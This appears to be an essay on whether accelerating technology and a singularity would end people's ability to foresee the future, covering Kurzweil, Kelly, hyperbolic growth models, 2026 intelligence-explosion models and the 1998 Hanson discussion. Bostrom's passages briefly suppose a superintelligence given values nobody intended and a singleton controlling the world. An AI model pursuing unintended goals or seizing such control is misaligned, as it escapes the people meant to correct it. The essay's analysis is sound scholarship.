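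Keeping up with change also requires understanding it in time. Sullivan (1998), in the email *Re: The Singularity*, imagined an 8086, a computer chip from the 1970s, trying to crack codes made by a far more advanced chip that changes its keys every day. The old chip would eventually find each key, but only after the key had changed. Sullivan insisted that "it would still be understanding", which seems right, but it would come too late to help the old chip read current messages.

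### How fast the view would shrink

Kurzweil's figures make it possible to work out what a steady acceleration would do to foresight. He estimates that the rate of "paradigm shift", meaning change in fundamental technical approaches, doubles every decade. Let a "standard year" be the amount of progress that one year brings at the pace of 2000. The pace t years after 2000 is then 2^(t/10) standard years per calendar year. Over the next h years, this adds up to

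14.4 × (2^((t+h)/10) − 2^(t/10)) standard years,

where 14.4 is 10 divided by the natural logarithm of 2.

Starting in 2000, it takes about 30 years to make as much progress as a century at the 2000 pace would bring. Kurzweil says 25, a figure that results from counting each whole decade at the pace reached at its end. That method gives 20 years of progress at the 2000 pace by 2010, another 40 by 2020 and the remaining 40 by 2025. It also gives roughly his 20,000 years of progress for the whole 21st century. Treating the acceleration as continuous gives about 14,800, but the difference matters little here.

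Now suppose that people can foresee only a fixed amount of change, as much as the decade after 2000 held. That is 14.4 standard years. Setting the sum above equal to 14.4 and solving for h gives the length of their view:

h = 10 × log₂(1 + 2^(−t/10)) years.

| Starting year | Pace compared with 2000 | Time to make a century of progress at the 2000 pace | Length of view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
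| 2000 | 1 | 30 years | 10 years |
| 2026 | 6 | 11 years | 2.2 years |
| 2045 | 23 | 3.9 years | 7.5 months |
| 2100 | 1,024 | 36 days | 5 days |

In the long run, the distance people can see into the future halves every ten years but never reaches zero. If the trend somehow lasted until 2200, they would still be able to see about seven minutes ahead. Foresight shrinks gradually until it is useless for most purposes, with no sudden cutoff at 2045 or any other date. Someone who needs five years' warning to build a power station would lose it before 2015, while someone who needs a month's warning would keep it until the 2070s.

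The result depends heavily on the assumption that people can foresee only a fixed amount of change. If that amount also doubled every decade, keeping pace with technology, people would always see ten years ahead. If it doubled every twenty years, they would still see about two years and nine months ahead in 2045. The model also treats foresight as a single quantity, although people can see further ahead on some questions than on others.

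A standard year of progress is also hard to define. People can count transistors, but there is no agreed unit for technological change as a whole. Someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and nuclear weapons. The decades since have not obviously brought several times as much of the kind of change that makes a life hard to plan.

Steady doubling also means that each doubling period brings as much progress as all of earlier history. With a doubling time of ten years, this is as true of the decade after 2100 as of the decade after 2000. Danaylov's list includes Kevin Kelly's definition of the singularity as the point where five minutes bring more change than the previous million years did. A curve that doubles every decade never reaches that point, because the doubling time would have to shrink to about five minutes.

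### Minds that run on faster clocks

A faster kind of mind could much more suddenly reduce how far ahead people can predict. Kurzweil notes that the basic operations of neurons are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. This doesn't mean a machine mind would think millions of times faster, because a brain runs about a hundred trillion connections at once and a machine may need many operations to produce one thought. But if engineers did build a weakly superhuman mind, in Vinge's sense, that ran a million times faster than a human one, it would experience a subjective year in about 32 seconds.

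For researchers who thought a million times faster than humans, ten years of thought would take just over five minutes. Even if a forecaster could predict what human researchers would work out over the next decade, a forecast covering the same amount of thought by these faster researchers would be out of date within minutes. While a committee met for two hours to decide what to do about them, they would have the equivalent of more than two centuries to think.

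The fast researchers would still have to wait for the rest of the world. A bacterial culture that takes a day to grow would take more than 2,700 years of their time. Concrete would set no faster, and a five-year clinical trial would still take five calendar years. Simulations could replace some experiments, but only where they are accurate, and checking their accuracy usually requires experiments. People might therefore lose track of mathematics and software within an afternoon but still be able to follow medicine and construction. Unenhanced people would then have very different horizons for different fields, and they could still plan in the slow ones.

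### Whether an exponential has a special point

Kurzweil's definition requires part of the curve of progress to differ from the rest. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), Kelly argued that no part does, and called the singularity "a traveling mirage". On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then shoots upward near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends. Kelly reproduced drawings by Philip Winston in which progress appears to become vertical in 30 years' time. When Winston extended the same curve by another ten years, the point that had looked vertical became part of the flat stretch, and a new vertical stretch appeared later. A chart drawn in 1800 would also have made the singularity seem imminent.

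If the pace of change doubles every decade, the next ten years bring twice as much change as the last ten, and the next fifty bring 32 times as much as the last fifty. These ratios are the same in 1800, 2000 and 2100, so the past would seem slow and the future frantic to people at any date.

Kelly's other evidence is weaker. Kurzweil had published a chart of major events in the history of life and technology, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points run in a nearly straight line toward the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, the singularity appeared to have already arrived. Kelly took the straight line to show exponential growth, but exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis only when the time axis is linear. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid" for this reason.

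The chart does support Kelly in a different way, because measuring time backward from the present helps produce a line that points to the present. An event 10,000 years before 2000 happened 9,800 years before 1800, and the difference is barely visible on a logarithmic scale. Franklin's version would therefore have looked much the same except for the most recent events, and its line would have pointed to 1800.

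In the rest of his reply, Kurzweil conceded that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same at every point, and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He said that the word was a metaphor for an event horizon, which he considered difficult but not impossible to see past, and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". But he argued that smooth growth can still reach a point at which it transforms the world. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million. This later growth changed how people lived, although it looks identical to the earlier growth on a logarithmic chart.

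This answer works, but the special point comes from something outside the curve. Growth from 80,000 computers to 80 million stands out because the number is no longer small compared with the world's population. Similarly, the lily pads reach a critical date because the lake has a fixed size. Kurzweil needs a fixed human quantity to compare with the pace of technology, and the obvious candidates are the times people take to learn things and make decisions.

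Suppose a researcher can read 250 papers a year, and her field publishes 100 a year now but doubles its output every decade. She can read everything for about 13 years and then begins to fall behind. The field's growth rate doesn't change at that point, and the timing depends on how fast she reads. A colleague who reads twice as fast falls behind ten years later, and one whose reading speed also doubles every decade never does. Kurzweil's enhanced humans and Sullivan's enthusiasts, who keep adjusting to the latest developments, are like this last colleague.

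At the pace of progress given in the table, a student would see about 4.6 standard years of progress during a four-year degree that began in 2000, and 104 during one that began in 2045. If a legislature took five years to pass a law, about six standard years of progress would separate the first draft from the final vote for a law drafted in 2000, and about 135 for one drafted in 2045.

But Kelly's objection still has some force if new knowledge is measured as a proportion of the total. If all technical knowledge grows at the same rate, 24% of what people know when the student graduates is less than four years old, whether she starts in 2000, 2045 or 2100. She also does not have to read everything. Physics students learn mechanics from a textbook chapter that replaces centuries of papers. Her ability to keep up depends on whether teachers and tools condense knowledge as quickly as researchers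 add to it, and neither Kelly nor Kurzweil settled that.

So an exponential can have special dates, but each applies to a particular person or institution. Courts might fall behind long before engineers do. When the essay resurfaced in February 2026, commenters in the Hacker News thread *The Singularity Is Always Near (2006)* suggested broader standards. One said that fitting progress on the scale of the industrial revolution into one lifetime "would surely be a big deal", even if the curve looks the same from every point. Another placed the singularity at the rate of progress that humanity "can no longer even collectively process". That standard would give everyone the same date, but a much later one, because billions of people can divide the work of keeping up. A third commenter objected that Kelly had criticized only exponential growth, although mathematical models of the singularity use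 curves that accelerate more sharply.

In comments on his repost of the essay in early 2026, Kelly accepted a different objection. A reader argued that the singularity was never about the rate of change. Just as water can cool steadily and then freeze, the reader suggested, society might reorganise abruptly while technology improves smoothly. Kelly replied "I plead guilty" to having confused such a phase transition with an intelligence explosion, and said that a phase transition could come "any day now". If he is right, a smooth curve offers less reassurance than his 2006 essay suggested, because people could track the curve accurately and still not foresee an abrupt change.

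### What it feels like from inside

Kelly had also argued in 2006 that people living through such a transition do not notice it. He told a story about cavemen around a fire, one of whom realises that they are all talking but cannot get the others to see what is new about it. Language transformed human life, but it presumably developed over so many generations that nobody experienced a break. The comparison is doubtful if the next transition takes twenty years, because most adults would then remember life before it.

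In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025) makes the same argument about a transition that he believes has already started: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Yet he finds the world "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He writes that people were amazed when AI could write a beautiful paragraph and soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel, as "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He describes progress as a single smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly makes the same point about exponentials, but Altman's use of it is more optimistic.

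Altman appears to use "event horizon" to mean a point of no return. His use of the term has little to do with limits on prediction, since he writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit" and forecasts systems that can produce novel insights in 2026 and possibly robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027. Fortune (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported that the claim was hotly debated but that new research suggested Altman might be right. Altman describes a "larval version" of self-improvement, in which people use AI to do AI research faster.

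Altman is less confident about foresight than the essay's tone suggests. He finds it "hard to even imagine" what people will have discovered by 2035. He also asks readers to compare how a forecast of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how the years in between actually felt. This is good evidence that people adapt quickly to changes, but also that they did not expect those changes. A person can find each year manageable and still be unable to say what the next five will bring, and planning a career or a pension depends on being able to predict those years.

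The single smooth curve also fits poorly with the essay's discussion of speeding up research, where Altman considers doing ten years of research in one year, or even in one month. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling per decade, research would become ten times faster than in 2025 only in about 2058, and 120 times faster in the 2090s. If either speed-up came in the 2030s, the doubling time would have shortened drastically. People would then have much less time to get used to each wonder before the next, and the experience of 2020 to 2025 would be a poor guide to how that felt.

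In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for the essay but attacked it for trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman does say that developers must solve the safety problems, but Mowshowitz's complaint points to a gap in the argument from experience. A gradual process can end badly, and people who have adapted to each earlier step may be slow to object to the last one.

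Opinions in 2026 about how fast change feels have been mixed. *Welcome to April 27, 2026*, from the newsletter The Innermost Loop, reports that Bostrom was most surprised by the length of the period of roughly human-level AI, which had already lasted three to five years and felt both alien and familiar. Smart, in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, told readers who felt "overwhelmed by the speed of change" that they were not alone. He believed that AI had crossed the threshold of self-improvement on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI said that a version of its model GPT-5.3-Codex had helped debug its own training. By late April, OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.5. That is fast, but much slower than the "effectively instantaneous" improvement in Smart's own definition, and people had more than two months to learn what had changed.

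## The view that growth curves reach a breaking point at a date

Kelly's objection to exponential curves doesn't apply to hyperbolic ones, because a hyperbolic formula goes to infinity at a particular date. Several researchers have published such dates, and the best known, 13 November 2026, has now passed. Hardly any of them thought the quantity they measured would really become infinite, so the dispute is over what the date means and whether anyone can predict what happens after it.

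### Where the infinity comes from

Suppose that a quantity N grows according to

dN/dt = aN^(1+e),

where a is a positive constant. This is Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge, with 1 + e in place of φ. Dividing both sides by N shows that the growth rate is aN^e, which rises with N if e is above zero.

To solve the equation for e above zero, collect the N terms on one side, giving N^−(1+e) dN = a dt, and integrate from a starting value N₀ at time zero:

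N₀^(−e) − N^(−e) = e·a·t.

Solving for N gives

N(t) = N₀ / (1 − e·a·N₀^e·t)^(1/e).

N becomes infinite when the expression in brackets reaches zero, at t* = 1/(e·a·N₀^e). Since a·N₀^e is the growth rate at the start, t* is 1 divided by the product of e and that rate. A population that starts out growing at 2% a year becomes infinite after 50 years if e = 1, and after 500 years if e = 0.1. The date gets later without limit as e approaches zero. At e = 0 the solution is N₀ multiplied by the exponential of at, which is finite at every date.

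Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) considers the general rule dA/dt = f(A), where A is the capability of an AI system. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. For f(A) = A log A, growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at every date. The usual power-law equation leaves out such cases, so a modeller who chooses it assumes from the start that any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity.

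### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied an equation of this kind to the number of people on Earth. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population down, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought that people might be different because they communicate. People form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. They therefore let the growth rate rise in proportion to N^(1/k), so that e is 1/k and the solution is

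N = K/(t₀ − t)^k.

They found 24 apparently independent estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the three constants by least squares. The date t₀ came out as 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. That range runs from 2021 to 2032, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was almost certainly not serious. K was (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹, and k was 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

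The rest of the forecast was half serious. The subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia". Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They believed that technology would keep feeding everyone, so our descendants would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted people to prevent this by cutting the average number of children per family to slightly more than two.

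The table compares their formula with the actual population. The dates for the third to sixth billion come from Johansen and Sornette (2001), *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
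| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 |

The formula predicted total population well for more than thirty years, and if anything its totals were too low. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still above the formula's figure in 1994. But real growth had fallen below the formula's rate much earlier. The population grew by about 2.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, against 1.7% in the formula. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% against 2.1%, and between 1987 and 1999 by 1.5% against 3.0%. This is why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) can date the visible divergence to the late 1970s, although the formula's total did not overtake the real one until the 1990s.

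The formula failed because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Food production kept up with the population, as von Foerster and colleagues had expected, but extra food and wealth no longer led to extra people. Families worldwide now average a little over two children, roughly the size von Foerster's group recommended, and most countries reached that size without the central control mechanism the group had in mind.

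### Later estimates of the date

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. In the version that Sandberg sets out, output depends on technology A and population L through the product AL raised to the power 1 − α, where α lies between 0 and 1. People multiply until output per person falls to subsistence level, so better technology means more people. More people also have more ideas, so technology grows at the rate BL, where B is a constant. Combining the two gives

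dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α]·L²,

which is the equation above with e = 1. Kremer tested the implication that the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, using estimates that went back a million years. It held roughly until a couple of centuries ago. He then changed the model to allow for richer people having fewer children.

Johansen and Sornette looked for a common breaking point in world population and world output from year 0 to 1998, the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790, and other share indices. All of these had grown faster than exponentially. A simple power law fitted to the population figures put the date at 2078, and fits to two share indices put it at 2067 and 2068. They considered these dates unreliable because many curves fitted the noisy data almost equally well. They then added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, and got 2052, give or take ten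 years, for both population and the economy.

That range doesn't overlap with the one from 1960, though both used two thousand years of population data. Stated margins of error cover only the uncertainty within a model, and here the choice of model mattered more. The added oscillations also make it easier to get a good fit by chance. Johansen and Sornette called an infinite population "clearly impossible on a finite Earth". They took the date as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, which they thought had probably begun when population growth peaked in 1970.

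Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) models world output since at least 10,000 BCE. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a probability distribution for the date when output becomes infinite, with a median of 2047. Most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. This fit is suspiciously close, since only a fifth of them should fall there if the model has the right amount of randomness. One likely reason is that figures for ancient economies are smooth reconstructions. Roodman did not think output would become infinite, and read the result mainly as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable.

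*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance of world output growing by 30% or more a year by 2043. However, growth in the richest countries has not sped up since about 1880. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains both the long acceleration and the later steady growth. For ten thousand years, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas and more output. This loop stopped when richer people no longer had more children, which is also why the 1960 forecast failed. AI could restart the loop if output can buy more AI workers. The old data is therefore relevant to AI, but a date taken from the old curve deserves little trust, because the curve describes a loop that stopped more than a century ago.

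A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* called the failure of Kremer's original model "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything". Population growth did accelerate for a long time before that, though. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in reply that the population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. He also agreed that growth rates can't go on rising forever.

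In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was already pushing the economy toward a singularity. In his model, whether one occurs depends on how easily information technology can replace ordinary labour and capital. Most of his tests suggested that no singularity was near.

### Doublings that add up to four years

Yudkowsky described a purely technological version in 1996, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave the idea a careful statement in 2010 under the name "speed explosion". Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the people who design computers. Now let the designers be programs of human ability that run on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

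2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. This is hyperbolic growth with e = 1 again. If the designers installed each small improvement at once, instead of waiting for a full doubling, the series would end even sooner, after about 2.9 years.

In Chalmers's version, each generation can also be 10% more intelligent than the last, so speed and intelligence both pass every finite level. He accepted that physical laws would prevent this. *The Singularity*, his later reply to critics, defines a singularity only as a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, with each generation of systems creating a more intelligent one.

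In practice, the prediction of infinite speed fails quite early. After twenty doublings, the designers think about a million times faster than people and have one minute to design, manufacture and install the next generation of processors. If making a chip takes at least three months, however fast its designers think, then each doubling also takes at least three months, and speed grows at most sixteenfold a year. That is extremely fast, but it is exponential growth, so there is no date at which speed becomes infinite. Ord calls the time needed for one trip around the loop the "generation time", and shows that growth can't become singular unless this time shrinks rapidly toward zero.

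Other limits apply even if manufacturing becomes very fast. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times faster if the rest can't be sped up, and that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Sandberg notes that physical resources can't grow exponentially forever, because nothing travels faster than light and so the volume of space anyone can reach grows only with the cube of time. But some of these limits are very high, and one kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre can hold up to about 10⁴³ bits of information. Physical limits therefore prevent infinite growth but still allow a long period of very fast growth.

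### AI research as the source of growth

The models published in 2026 apply the same mathematics to AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the amount of research labour. The standard equation is

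dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ,

leaving out a constant. Here λ measures how much faster research goes with more labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, twice the efficiency means twice the labour. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c is a constant. So e is λ − β, and growth blows up if λ is larger than β.

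In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through an example using the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give e = 0.39. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take 19 months. The other rows of the table repeat this calculation for other values of e.

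| λ − β | Time for infinitely many doublings |
| --- | --- |
| 0.39 | 1.6 years |
| 0.20 | 2.9 years |
| 0.10 | 5.6 years |
| 0.01 | 54 years |
| 0 or below | never |

The date therefore depends on a small difference between two numbers that are both hard to measure. Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find doesn't settle the matter by itself, because β already represents that effect and λ is just as important. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, since researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's efforts. With β at 1.01, any λ up to 1 rules out an explosion. The 19 months requires instead that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6.

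Research also needs computing power for experiments and training data, and Chan and colleagues say that limits on either may slow software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a richer economy could pay for more of both, which might relieve those bottlenecks. Li and colleagues prove that in their models any fixed delay between inventing an improvement and using it prevents a blow-up, even if λ is well above β, although growth can still be faster than exponential.

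It is also unclear whether efficiency is the right thing to measure. Ord observes that these equations describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because A measures how much work of a given quality the computers can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) illustrates the problem with an implication of the simple model, which is that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. That is hard to believe, so the paper separately tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An infinite A in the simple model would mean an infinite supply of work at the existing level of quality, which would not amount to Vinge's strong superhumanity.

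### From a broken formula to a hidden future

The future after the date may still be foreseeable even though the formula has no value there, because formulas often break down in situations where the outcome is easy to predict. For example, a simple formula for water swirling round a plughole divides by the distance from the centre, so it gives an infinite speed at the centre, but we can still predict that the bath will empty.

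The population formula also had to fail well before its date, for reasons that were known in 1960. Its growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to about 34% a year at the start of 2024. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so even if each of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by only about 25% a year. Sandberg describes a revised version of the model in which a limit on human reproduction removes the singularity. The original date was only an upper limit on how long one equation could stay accurate, and it did not limit what people could predict by other means.

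A blow-up also doesn't show what will replace the old pattern. Growth might level off, turn exponential, or reverse. Johansen and Sornette dated an "abrupt" change of regime to 1970, but population growth slowed so gradually that most people living through the change didn't notice. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Demographers could make such a projection because they studied births and deaths by age instead of extending the curve.

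As Ord points out, a hyperbola may still describe most of the growth well. In a model by Bostrom that Thorstad criticizes, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. If the model held for the thousandfold increase and then failed, it would have failed only about three days before the predicted singularity, and someone who used it would have correctly predicted an enormous change.

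Chance, not the infinity, limits foresight in such models. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random times, each one doubling the AI's efficiency. With the same numbers as before, the average time to the explosion is again 19 months, but the explosion has a 5% chance of coming before about 10 months and a 5% chance of coming after about 32. This spread remains even for a forecaster who knows λ and β exactly, and it stays just as wide in proportion to the time left, however close the explosion is. To have a 95% chance of finishing a twelve-month preparation in time, people would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. In the example it starts at 4.5 months, so even starting on the first day would give them less than a 95% chance. Li and colleagues intend these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, but the figures show that a simple, well-understood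 process can still give unreliable warning.

### The trilemma about the word

A 2023 philosophical criticism of the singularity is a trilemma aimed at anyone who believes that a technological singularity will probably happen soon and that people should act now to make it go well. If "singularity" is meant literally, it refers to a mathematical artefact that appears in theories but probably never in nature. If it is a metaphor for radical change driven by accelerating technology, the evidence doesn't support the claim, because the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential. If it has neither meaning, the claim is nonsense. The conclusion is that researchers should give up the concept.

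Ord's account of models gives the best reply to the objection about literal singularities. Scientists routinely use equations with singularities while denying that anything will become infinite, a position the trilemma does not allow for. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, and it still predicts the motions of the planets. An equation for AI progress could similarly be accurate up to some very high level and wrong beyond it.

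The S-curve objection is a good reason to distrust a simple extrapolation, and the fate of the 1960 forecast supports it. But the objection doesn't show where the curve levels off. If machine intelligence levels off at a thousand times the human level, everything people fear or hope for could still happen during the steep part of the curve. The early data can't reveal the ceiling, so forecasters have to estimate it from facts about computing and research. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which responds to recent criticism by philosophers, takes a similar position. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but considers it credible that self-improvement could soon change AI systems enough to matter for safety.

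The charge of meaninglessness is the weakest, because Chalmers's definition is neither mathematical nor metaphorical. People could recognise a clear case of a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence, even if they disagree about what counts as "rapid" or "far more". The trilemma is a stronger objection to people who calculate the date on which a curve becomes infinite and conclude that nobody can predict what comes after it. They take the date from the literal meaning of "singularity" and the conclusion from the metaphor, and they need a further reason to connect the two.

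## The view that the future is blurred but not hidden

Many people who expect superintelligence think they can say something about what will follow it. They think that forecasts, like those about anything else, get vaguer the further they reach past its arrival, but never suddenly become worthless. Most of the arguments for this view come from a discussion Robin Hanson organised in 1998 about Vinge's idea.

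Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea critically. His 34 invitees included himself, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen people wrote comments, but of these five only Hanson did. Vinge replied to each commenter. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In *ANNOUNCE*, Chislenko (1998) advertised the published version by quoting a description of the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview".

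The commenters surprised Vinge by mostly disputing his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In his earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

### Not known and not knowable

Bostrom objected that Unpredictability, the third of the claims he had distinguished, is a very strong claim. We can easily accept that we know little about the world after superintelligence, but saying that we can't know more requires an argument against every forecasting method that anyone might try before the event. Similarly, a mathematician can't conclude that a problem has no solution just because nobody has solved it. Bostrom added that if we could know nothing, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

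He also predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he expected some of their behaviour to be predictable through economic reasoning. The first prediction conflicted with Vinge's suggestion that we see no alien civilisations because they are too weird to interact with.

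Mitchell Porter, another commenter, later joked on the email list that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing some possibilities and flipping a coin. He reported that superintelligence would not expand at nearly the speed of light. Confident forecasts on yes-or-no questions have to be more accurate than a coin flip, and nobody can yet say whether Bostrom's are.

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was the "track hypothesis". It holds that the people who build a superintelligence can influence its values, and that its technology will let it make the world conform to those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out what state of the world would best satisfy each. Bostrom called these end states attractors. Once events were on a track toward an attractor, they would continue until they reached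 it, and the superintelligence would have arranged matter throughout the colonised region into structures containing as much as possible of whatever it valued.

This forecast assumes that the superintelligence keeps the values it starts with. Bostrom argued that intelligence alone would not make it abandon them for worthier ones. He thought a superintelligence could want only to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one like that. But he conceded that its builders might make a serious mistake and give it values that nobody intended. This weakens the forecast a great deal, because a mistake could produce the park-bench goal or many others that a forecaster could not predict by studying what influential people want.

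Even knowing which value will prevail may not allow many predictions. In a post that November, Bostrom said that one could imagine a "singleton", a single power in charge of the whole world, adopting any of a large number of goals. One of his examples was letting humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion. Someone who knew that this goal would prevail could predict little coercion but almost nothing about what everyone would do with their freedom.

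Bostrom himself acknowledged another limit. If the dominant value were pleasure, it might be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter contained the most pleasure, and even someone who calculated it would not know what such intense pleasure felt like. He accepted that posthumans could, in this sense, be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But we could still predict many things about them. For example, a thirty-year-old demographer can estimate how many people will be over ninety in 2060 without knowing what it is like to be ninety.

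### Whether people are like goldfish

Hanson thought the goldfish comparison was wrong about why goldfish fail to understand us. In his view, a mind's ability to grasp the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all, as people can and goldfish apparently can't, and on how much it knows about minds. He pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a vast range of claims. If human minds are already general, a superhuman mind may have no further step of that kind to take. He admitted that understanding the best new minds might require concepts nobody had yet developed, but saw little reason to think people couldn't develop or learn them.

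Sullivan took this argument further. People seem able to act as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough memory and time. He compared the difference between us and a superhuman mind to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be more like that between a wristwatch and a computer, and he thought that believing a mind could be above ours in this way was a matter of faith.

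But being general in this sense doesn't help much in practice. Kurzweil's lower estimate for a human brain is 10^16 calculations per second. A person doing one calculation a second would need more than 300 million years to follow one second of that brain's thought, and might still not understand it. Foresight requires a much shorter description that is still accurate enough to use, and the theory of universal machines doesn't guarantee that one exists. This objection is weaker against Hanson's claim than against Sullivan's, because Hanson argued only that we can understand the general nature of other minds.

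Hanson also argued that the limits of individuals need not be limits for humanity, since groups already manage systems that no single member understands. Sullivan gave the Boeing 747 as an example. Groups can design an airliner because they can divide it into parts that affect one another in a limited number of ways. The engineers who design the wing need to know the weight and thrust of the engines, but not how to design a turbine blade. If understanding a superhuman plan meant holding a thousand interacting parts in one's head at once, adding more people would not help. None of the commenters gave an example of such an idea or showed that no such ideas exist.

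Yudkowsky, then a fervent supporter of the singularity, opposed this confidence most strongly. He argued that people who imagine life afterwards unknowingly carry over assumptions from their own world. Those assumptions ultimately depend on evolution, everyday physics and the way mortals deal with one another, none of which he thought would survive. He therefore proposed testing any argument about the period by asking whether you could program it into an AI that starts as a blank slate.

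This test is useful but harsh. Bostrom's prediction about economic rationality passes only if someone can explain why there would be several agents and a shortage of resources, and Yudkowsky questioned both. Yudkowsky's own comment did not obviously pass either. He wrote that our bodies, our physics and our society "will evaporate", which is as definite as anything the other commenters predicted.

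### Ruling some futures out

Michael Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, said that a future is predictable to some extent if we do not give all the possibilities equal probabilities. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had enough information to consider it very likely. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that we can't make useful predictions about a world in which AI is dominant.

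Nielsen was right that prediction doesn't require certainty, but his standard is too easy to meet. Anyone can give unequal probabilities to different futures, and the result may be worse than admitting ignorance. The Brier score is one way to check. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so someone who always says 90% does better than someone who always says 50% only if more than 70% of the events happen. In 1996, people could trust an election forecast partly because polls had a long record, but no forecaster has a record on worlds run by superintelligence.

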